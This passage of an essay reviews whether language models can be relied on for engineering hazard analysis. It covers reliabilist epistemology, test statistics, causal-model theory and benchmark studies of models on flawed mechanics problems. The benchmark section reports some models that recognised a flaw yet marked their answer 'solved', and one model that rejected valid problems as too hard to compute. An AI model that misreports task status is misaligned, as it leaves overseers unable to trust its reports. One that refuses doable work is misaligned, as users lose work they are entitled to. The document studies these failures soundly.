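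*Beyond transparency* (2025) defines the alternative, computational reliabilism, as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm's inner workings, including formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of the experts who built it.

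*Beyond transparency* argues against the view that people need access to a program's inner workings to be justified in believing its output. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Someone could follow every step of such a program and, on that view, be justified in believing its verdict, but a reliabilist would reject the program because it is unreliable. This is a fair point against trusting a hazard rating because it comes with a sensible-looking explanation.

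The weak part of the definition is "most of the time". A tool that listed every minor fault in a car but missed the one that kills people would still be right most of the time. Humphreys makes this objection, and Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, tries to answer it. Suppose a face-recognition program has a long record of identifying the right suspects, and then picks out an innocent person. The error hardly changes the program's accuracy, but Humphreys holds that one error of this kind, which he calls statistically insignificant but serious, is enough reason to stop judging the program reliable.

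Durán's engineering example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed while converting the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

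Durán replies that serious errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the Ariane case, nobody had adequately verified that the old software suited the new rocket's flight dynamics. Durán therefore looks for conditions under which users should suspend or revise their trust, so that a single error need not end it. This preserves reliabilism as a theory of justification but somewhat weakens the claim that only the record counts. The software had an excellent record on Ariane 4, and the missing check concerned what would change if it flew on a faster rocket, which is a causal question.

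### How much human teams miss

A defender of language models can also ask how reliable the present method is. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined two hospital teams in the same English NHS trust that had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 potential failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

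The overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many failures neither team found. Ecologists count the fish in a pond the same way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish appear in the next. The first team found 17 of the second team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the first team's own 50 failures were also 34% of the total, there were about 147 (50 ÷ 0.34). The two lists together contained 83 different failures, so neither team found about 64. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all failures were equally easy to find. The true total is higher if some failures were obvious to everyone, and lower if the teams described the same failure in different words.

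Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents over three years were of types neither team had listed. Seven of these were omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often. Applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose" would have identified this failure immediately.

Specialists in industrial risk disagree too, at least in their numerical estimates. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Six of them estimated how often particular accidents would happen.

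| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | about 25,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | about 1,400 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 150 |
| Major leak from the feed pipeline | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 |

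For the truck's unloading arm, one team expected an accident every 270 years and another expected one every 6.7 million years. Many of the differences came from the teams' assumptions. One team counted 10 metres of the feed pipeline and another counted 1,000, yet the first team got a leak frequency ten times higher because it expected outside impacts to be the main cause.

The teams did better at finding hazards than at rating them. Lauridsen and colleagues say that all seven identified the most important hazardous events, and the six that gave numbers agreed on which accident was least likely. This is a good result for experienced people assessing a familiar kind of plant, an ammonia store.

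Given these results, it is unreasonable to reject a language model just because it misses some hazards or gives a debatable occurrence rating. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar allowance for robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes. But people and models have to be compared on the same designs, and a poor result for people is not evidence that a model does well. Disagreement between teams is also useful, since the two hospital lists together were much better than either alone. If every company in an industry uses the same model, however, the same omission may appear in all their worksheets.

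### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company tests a model on n past designs, each with one known hazard, and the model finds the hazard every time. Let p be the probability that it misses the hazard in such a case. If the cases are independent, the probability that it finds all n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record is compatible with many values of p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

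(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A clean record on 300 designs supports only the claim that the model's miss rate is below 1%. If the model misses one hazard, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases. These bounds hold only if the cases are independent, and 300 rows from the worksheets of a single pump family may amount to only a handful of separate tests.

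The rule strengthens Humphreys's objection. One response is to measure the miss rate for lethal hazards separately. But if only 2% of the 300 hazards are lethal, the company has a clean record on just six of them. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate for lethal hazards, compared with 1% for all hazards, so the test has established very little about the hazards that matter most.

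Software engineers met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who is willing to test for only 1,000 hours but needs a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe from the start that the program is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

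Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from the time testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

Their analysis contains an exception that helps the case for language models. The figure of 1.14 million years applies to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. A system that received one input a month, but that engineers could test at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Hazard analysis is closer to this second case, because a company may analyse a few dozen designs a year but could run a model on thousands of test cases in a weekend.

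But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which is the main obstacle for hazard analysis. Few companies have 30,000 past designs, and fewer know all the hazards of each one. Worksheets by human teams would make an incomplete answer key. A model that reproduced both hospital lists perfectly would get full marks even though it missed omitted doses, and it might lose marks for a false alarm if it did list them. Incident reports are a better key, but they cover only harms that have already happened and been reported.

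Regulators have not solved the problem by measurement either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for airliner software, which relies on good development practice and documentation rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could verify such a limit with enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain an important part of claims about software dependability.

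For the rarest and worst failures, engineers already accept systems partly on grounds other than a measured record. They keep critical parts simple and separate, and reuse designs they know. This counts against the view that only measured reliability matters, because there is often no adequate measurement of how likely such failures are.

### When a record carries over to a new design

The rule of three also assumes that the next case resembles the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that a record on old products supports a claim about a new one only if the two are highly similar, and that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. They ask, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system.

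A short record of success gives limited assurance about the next project, even if that project is exactly like the earlier ones. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini consider this estimate probably optimistic, because the next project is likely to differ from the others.

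A company can make its test cases similar to the designs on which it will use the model, without any causal knowledge, by sampling them at random from the same population. Ordinary statistics then justify applying the test results to that population. This could work for a manufacturer that makes hundreds of pump variants every year, but not for designs that nobody has drawn yet, which is where the sceptics' argument from novelty applies.

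For those designs, somebody has to argue that the differences do not matter, and it is hard to see how they could do so without a causal argument. Any two designs differ in many ways, including colour, supplier, size and load path. Counting the differences does not help, because any measure based on shared parts would have rated the original and altered Hyatt Regency walkways nearly identical, even though the alteration doubled the load on the upper connection. Littlewood and Strigini make the more general point that reinforcing one part of a structure can redirect the strain to another part that was not built for it, so even a series of small improvements may introduce a new fault.

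A defender of measured reliability can fairly point out that the company needs to know whether the change makes the model more likely to miss something, and that it could investigate this without a theory of how the model works. It could test the model on designs that appeared after its training ended, sort them by how unusual they are, and see whether the miss rate rises. If the rate stays flat across a wide range, that is evidence that the model will do as well on the next unusual design. But the engineers still have to decide which kinds of unusualness to include. A test that varied the size and material of walkways but never the way they hung would not have shown whether the model could catch the flaw in the Hyatt Regency walkways. The engineers can supply the knowledge needed to make that choice, so the model doesn't need to have it.

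### How reliable a model needs to be

Defenders also reply that the billion-hour standard is the wrong one for this job. A failed flight computer can bring down an aircraft within seconds, but if a model leaves a hazard out of a draft FMEA, a colleague may add it or a prototype test may reveal it. Durán describes the same arrangement in forensic science, where DNA and other evidence provide a safety net for face recognition. The safety net is missing when the algorithm's answer is the only evidence.

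Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which analysts may not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs.

This is a good argument for using a model as one contributor among several, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model misses 20% of hazards and a team working separately also misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same hazard only 4% of the time. Experiments with software suggest that their misses would overlap more than this. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply,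 partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The same could easily happen with hazards. Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard, and the model and the team each miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% overall. The share both miss is now (0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 6.25%, and nearly all of those hazards are hard ones. The calculation also assumes the team makes its own list before it reads the model's.

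Defenders can add that no engineer has a clean record on 30,000 designs either. Companies trust engineers with new designs because the engineers have passed examinations, worked under supervision and answered colleagues' questions about what would happen if a support moved or a valve stuck. Companies judge whether engineers understand a design by their record of correct answers, including answers about cases they had not seen before, without inspecting their brains.

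The two sides are closer than they appear, because engineers also measure causal understanding by testing. A model's scores on 300 familiar pumps and on 300 pumps with an altered seal, fluid or load both measure reliability. But only the second score gives a company much reason to rely on the model when the next pump differs from the familiar ones.

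## Whether models reason from physical causes or from familiar patterns

A language model that answers correctly about an altered pump may have reasoned from the physics, or it may have matched the pump to something similar in its training text and happened to be right. To tell these apart, researchers have studied what information a system needs to cope with change, looked for physical laws inside trained networks, and set problems on which a familiar method gives the wrong answer. Results on these problems are the most useful evidence for engineers. The best current models do well on the problems, but they make some strange mistakes.

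### What coping with change requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any system that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The system can be a doctor, an image classifier or anything else that makes decisions from the information it has. Good decisions are those with low regret, which is the amount by which the system's average payoff falls short of the best possible one. The changes are interventions, such as holding a variable at a fixed value or shifting it by a constant, and the system knows which change has occurred.

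The proof recovers the causal model from the system's decisions alone. The fleet of machines with brackets can illustrate the idea. Suppose an inspector has to label an unseen frame "cracked" or "sound" and earns a fixed sum for a correct label. With probability p, the machine comes from a batch whose frames somebody has deliberately cracked. Otherwise it comes from a fleet in which engineers have fitted every machine with the bracket, and c is the crack rate in that fleet. The chance that the frame is cracked is

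p + (1 − p) × c

An inspector who always makes the best choice will switch from "sound" to "cracked" when this chance reaches one half. An observer can therefore raise p step by step, note where the switch happens, and calculate

c = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

A switch at p ≈ 0.29 means c is 30%, as in causal model A. A switch at p ≈ 0.39 means c is 17.5%, as in causal model B. The observer learns which causal model the inspector's choices are based on, even if the inspector never mentions brackets.

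By asking enough questions of this kind, an observer can recover the whole causal structure behind the payoff in almost every environment. If the system has a small regret, the observer recovers an approximate version that may lack the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. If a language model stayed accurate however engineers altered a design, it would have to have causal knowledge of that design, so a critic could not accept its record of accuracy and still object that it lacked understanding. But a system cannot stay accurate under every alteration if its training data fit more than one causal model, as the fleet's crack records do.

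The theorem doesn't show that any language model has a causal model. It applies only to a system that does well after changes to every variable in the environment, and nobody has shown this for a language model and a real machine. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal structure, but they leave open whether present training methods are good enough. Their proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, though a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims to extend it to decisions that do.

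### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and answered questions that Kepler's geometry could not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

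Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used masses and distances to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn this formula.

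Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Each of the five samples produced a different best formula, and in one the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple comparison method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

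The same study suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained other networks on moves from the board game Othello and had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training had rewarded the networks for telling positions apart only when the difference affected the next move. By the same logic, training on old hazard worksheets rewards a model for noticing the design differences that change what engineers write. The design change that mattered at the Hyatt Regency would hardly have altered the worksheet, so this training would give a model little reason to notice it.

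Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure on orbits to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each bin. The network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

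When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they determine the planet's position and velocity. So the same kind of network can learn either description, depending on how many past positions it is designed to use.

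The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, however, because it was less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the more accurate network on ordinary orbits would have picked the one whose method was less like Newton's law. That choice would matter if conditions changed. For example, if a star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, while continuing the old ellipse would predict another orbit. Liu and colleagues did not test such a case. They used a single strength of gravity throughout, so even their "Newtonian" network could not learn how the star's mass affects the orbit.

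These networks were trained only on coordinates, whereas commercial language models were trained on many statements of Newton's laws, so the orbit results don't show that commercial models lack those laws. But the results show that a model can predict almost perfectly without a usable physical law, which is a reason to test for the law separately.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Assuming an inverse-square law would have left only one constant to find, yet most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well out of date. Still,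 the results suggest a difference between knowing a law and recognising that it applies to a problem, which also appears in later work.

### Questions that alter familiar facts

Early benchmarks tested causal reasoning in words. CLadder, from 2023, poses questions at all three of Pearl's levels of causal reasoning. Corr2Cause, from the same year, lists correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. The models of that time did little better than chance on Corr2Cause. Some improved with special training but got worse again when researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many such results in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and report that language models do worse on abstract or unfamiliar topics, tend to stick to learned patterns when the context shifts, and can change their answers when someone rephrases a question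 without changing its logic. Much of the work they cite concerns models from GPT-3 to o1-mini, so it is a better guide to what to test for than to how current models will do. *Caliper* (2026) tests whether models follow a question's wording or its causal structure on CLadder and two similar benchmarks. It presents its findings as a limitation of the standard test, in which a model gets no examples, and makes no claim about the best that models could do.

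A better way to separate recall from inference is to change a familiar fact and leave the consequences unstated. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) does this for image generators, with 1,092 groups of three prompts. The first prompt in each group follows the real laws of nature, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law without describing the result. For example, the third prompt might say that ice is denser than water and ask for a picture of an ice cube in a glass of water. A generator that draws the cube floating has followed the familiar pattern. The second prompt is a control, because a generator that fails even when told where the cube lies may just be bad at drawing unusual scenes. An engineering test needs a similar control to distinguish a model that can't do the mechanics from one that can but doesn't check the information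 it was given.

### A beam that cannot rest where the gauge says

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, built such a test for mechanics and ran it on 14 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late September and early October 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of problems, six in each of five families. Each pair has a valid version and a version that differs in a single number or statement, which makes the situation physically impossible.

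| Problem | What makes one version impossible |
|---|---|
| Steel beam over two spans, with a support that has settled | The load is greater than the load at which the beam collapses |
| Beam resting on a bed that can push up but not pull down | A gauge reading contradicts the way the beam lifts |
| Curved strip that should snap from one shape to another | The curve is too shallow to snap |
| Turbine disk in a spin test | The test speed is above the speed at which the disk bursts |
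| Disk shrunk tightly onto a shaft | The text calls the fit tight after the spin test has loosened it |

Yang and Wang solved every problem by two independent numerical methods, which had to agree to one part in a million. OpenSees, a separate structural analysis program, confirmed every planted flaw in the first three families. They generated new numbers for the problems and kept only numbers for which common textbook shortcuts get at least one answer wrong by more than 10%. In one trial problem, a shortcut for the curved strip gave the snapping force to within 0.3% but got the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%, so a reviewer who checked only the force would have missed the error.

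In one of the beam problems, a 7.8-metre beam rests on a bed that acts like a row of springs. The beam carries loads of 130 kN at 3.7 metres from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 metres. For every millimetre the beam sinks, the bed pushes back with about 30.4 kN per metre of length. Where the beam rises, the bed exerts no force.

A rough calculation is enough to show which way the left end moves. The two loads together act like a single load of 640 kN at

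(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 ≈ 5.69 metres

from the left end. A perfectly stiff beam stays in full contact with the bed only if this point lies in the middle third of its length, between 2.6 and 5.2 metres. Here it lies further right, so the beam tips and its left end rises. The bed's pressure then forms a triangle, and for its centre to sit under the load, the contact must be 3 × (7.8 − 5.69) ≈ 6.3 metres long. The remaining 1.5 metres hang in the air, and the left end is about 1.6 mm above the bed.

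The actual beam also bends, and the full calculation, which allows for this, shows that 2.15 metres lift off and the left end rises by 3.49 mm. A gauge at the left end reads 3.49 mm upward in the valid version of the problem, but 2.84 mm downward in the impossible version. The downward reading would require the bed to push up on the left end with about 86 kN per metre, but with these loads the end does not touch the bed. The equations allow only one resting position, so no other arrangement could produce that reading.

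Both versions ask the same five questions about the beam, and the prompt gives no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply has to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Four models replied to the impossible version as follows:

- GPT-6 Astra calculated an uplift of about 3.49 mm, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it, and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it set the gauge aside, gave the correct figures for the lifted beam, and reported "solved".
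- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as proof that the left end was still in contact, and reported "solved".
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the gauge reading as an input and built its whole answer on it.

### Which models rejected the impossible versions

Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if the model reported "cannot solve" or gave no answer. They also set 25 separate, valid problems from the same families to measure how well each model could do the mechanics.

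| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible versions rejected (of 30) | Valid versions wrongly rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
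| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The top rows are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat causal facts they have read. The models had no tools or solver, the numbers were new, and the usual shortcuts failed. To see that the gauge reading is impossible, a model has to work out what these particular loads do to the beam. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, 275 of the models' 279 rejections named the planted flaw. Within these five families, the best models have a good deal of causal understanding in the testable sense.

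Familiar patterns play a larger part in the answers of models further down the table. Sonnet 5 got 12 of the 25 valid problems wrong, and seven of those wrong answers matched a known textbook shortcut. gpt-oss-120b rejected more valid problems than impossible ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculations were too hard to do by hand, so its rejections were of no value.

A model that is good at mechanics may still fail to question a flawed problem. Opus 4.8 solved three more valid problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only 7 impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. A company that chose a model by its score on ordinary engineering questions could easily pick the one that more often accepts false premises.

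Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw but still reported "solved", and in 11 of them the model had answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of those 11 involved the beam and its gauge, where it is fairly natural to ignore a doubtful reading. An engineer might do the same and tell a colleague. But a program that read only the status would have passed on all 11 as solved. Six of the 11 replies explained the correction in a field that software could read, and the other five mentioned it only in the prose.

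Older models went wrong earlier in their reasoning. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it then gave figures for the impossible state. Sonnet 5 often made the check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 usually made no check.

These descriptions of the misses are less certain than the scores. Two language models sorted the replies into categories, and a third settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models being tested, and no human expert checked their work. The two raters agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes. The finding about corrected problems is more certain because Yang and Wang also compared the figures in those replies with their answer keys.

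Results on a set of 20 easier pairs may worry engineers more, because most rows in a hazard worksheet are similarly easy. These pairs covered standard single-topic mechanics, with flaws such as missing or contradictory data. The seven models that solved at least 22 of the 25 harder problems failed to reject the flawed version in 43 of 140 cases. In 25 of those 43, the reply showed no sign of any check, which never happened in these models' 13 misses on the harder set. The two sets contain different kinds of flaw, so the comparison is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that a hard problem forces a model to work through the mechanics, which exposes the contradiction, while an easy one can be answered by a routine method.

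### How the results changed on a second run

Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 impossible problems in its first run, then 26 and 29 in two repeats. When Yang and Wang ran the same prompts again about a day after the first round, it rejected 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions, down from 29. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or Opus 5 varies more than three runs had shown.

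This undid one of the study's main findings. In the first round, Opus 5 rejected far more impossible problems than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the second, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, and the difference was no longer significant. Sonnet 5.5 still did better than Sonnet 5, but a usage limit cut the rerun short, so that comparison rests on only 10 of the 21 planned pairs.

Results on the 25 valid problems also varied between runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 23 in its first run but solved only the same 16 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 each time. A company that tests a model once and relies on the score for a year is therefore taking a risk, even if it changes nothing.

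### Giving the model a way to report a flaw

In the second round, Yang and Wang also tested a new answer format, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and required the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. They did not add any instruction to check the problem. Each cell below gives the count with the ordinary format, then the count with the new one.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Pairs with both right |
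|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The format raised rejections of flawed problems to nearly the maximum, but three of the four models then solved fewer valid problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also began to reject valid problems, with two rejections each. The change was well worthwhile for Opus 5 but had no benefit for Sonnet 5.5, which had rejected most flawed problems without it.

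Asking a model for a defect type probably makes it look for one. Opus 5 may have already seen the flaws and lacked only a word for them, since all its misses in the first round had stated the flaw. But most of Opus 4.8's misses had not. Other results in the study also suggest that models find more flaws when asked to look. Given worked solutions to check, some of which contained a wrong step, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 detected the error in all 21 flawed ones. On the easier set of flawed problems, a prompt that combined the new status with an instruction to check raised the seven strongest models' rejections from 97 to 135 of 140, with only two false alarms.

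A model's score at finding faults can depend on whether the prompt asks for them, so a test with one kind of prompt does not reliably show how the model will do with the other. This is fairly encouraging for hazard analysis, where the whole task is to ask for faults. But a model told to look for faults may do the underlying mechanics less well, so an engineer should measure both its fault-finding and its mechanics.

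### A contradiction is easier to find than an omission

It is far from certain that the study's findings apply to other machines. Five families of problems are a small sample of mechanics, and Yang and Wang chose them partly because Sonnet 5 had failed on trial versions, so Sonnet 5's low scores are unsurprising. The problems were text only. The models also had to do all the arithmetic in their replies. A model with access to a solver might do better, or it might accept the solver's output with less checking.

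The larger difficulty is that every flaw can be detected from the problem statement. The gauge reading conflicts with the loads, so a model that solves the beam will run into the conflict even if it wasn't looking for one. The questions also provide a hint, since one is about how far the end of the beam rises. A hazard that nobody has mentioned can't be found this way. At the Hyatt Regency, the two-rod drawings described a structure that builders could and did put up. The figures in them were consistent, and there was no prompt to check how much load the upper connection would carry.

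A test closer to hazard analysis would give a model two versions of an unfamiliar structure that differ by one small change in the load path, and ask only for a list of failure modes with ratings. A model that reasons from physical causes should rate the affected connection differently in the two lists. A model that relies on familiar patterns would produce nearly the same list for both versions, and each list would look reasonable by itself.

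## How well models find and rate hazards

A hazard analysis requires, at least, listing the hazards, tracing how each one would lead to harm, and rating the risk. In published tests, language models are fairly good at listing hazards but much less reliable at tracing and rating them. Many of these tests used models that are now two or three years old. Some also measured how closely a model's worksheet resembled an expert's, which is a poor measure of whether the worksheet is correct.

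The most detailed recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all three jobs for cars. It uses 3,000 hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) records that certified safety engineers wrote in workshops for industrial projects. Every record concerns the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and other road users vary. A model's score therefore depends on how well it handles the driving situation.

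Wu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 of the records. For each one, a model received the driving situation and three solved examples. It had to describe the hazardous event and the resulting hazard, name the persons at risk, rate severity, exposure and controllability, and state a safety goal. It also had to estimate the fault tolerant time interval, roughly how long a fault can last before it may cause harm. A lookup table then turned the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), so a wrong ASIL always came from a wrong rating.

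The nine models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from 2026. None came from Anthropic, and the set did not include GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Yang and Wang's mechanics problems. Each model went through the cases twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first.

### Listing hazards

When they answered directly, the models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The task was easy because the prompt already named the other road user.

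Familiar products also suit language models. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams used ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. They asked it to list failure modes, fill in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table, suggest safeguards, and advise designers, users and regulators. Product safety professionals assessed the output. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failure modes and safeguards than at the other tasks. Some results contained errors and inconsistencies, and the professionals found its advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. Other models they sampled had similar strengths and weaknesses.

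The choice of products favoured the model. Collier and colleagues drew them from a US database of 8,753 recalls going back to 1973, and window-blind cords alone have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. A model could list such hazards from memory. The prompts also named only a type of product, so the model had no particular design to understand.

Results for control systems are more mixed. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the ChatGPT of that year carry out a system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) of an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with lists that experts had already published. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from one short request, it missed some actions on the experts' lists and found some that were not on them. When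 the team led it through STPA one step at a time, without correcting its answers, it found everything on the experts' lists and more.

However, those lists are fairly easy to match. For the brake command, the experts listed four entries: no braking, braking when there is no collision risk, braking too late, and braking for too long or too briefly. Anyone who applied STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the word "brake" would get much the same list.

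Thomas (2024), who helped develop STPA at MIT, got a much worse result from the method's first step in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. Thomas gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as the satellite entering an orbit from which it cannot recover. ChatGPT instead listed failures of parts, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. After Thomas told it to follow the required wording, it listed more part failures, including an onboard processing unit that fails to carry out commands correctly. Thomas needed 22 prompts and two hours to get two usable hazards. ChatGPT never produced some of the losses and hazards that human practitioners had identified in earlier satellite projects.

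Sceptics would expect this kind of mistake from a model trained largely on worksheets from older, part-by-part methods. Thomas also noticed exact phrases from published STPA examples in the answers, some out of date or wrong. But this was a single session with simple prompts and a 2024 model. Thomas says beginners typically need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to do it, but he did not run a matched trial.

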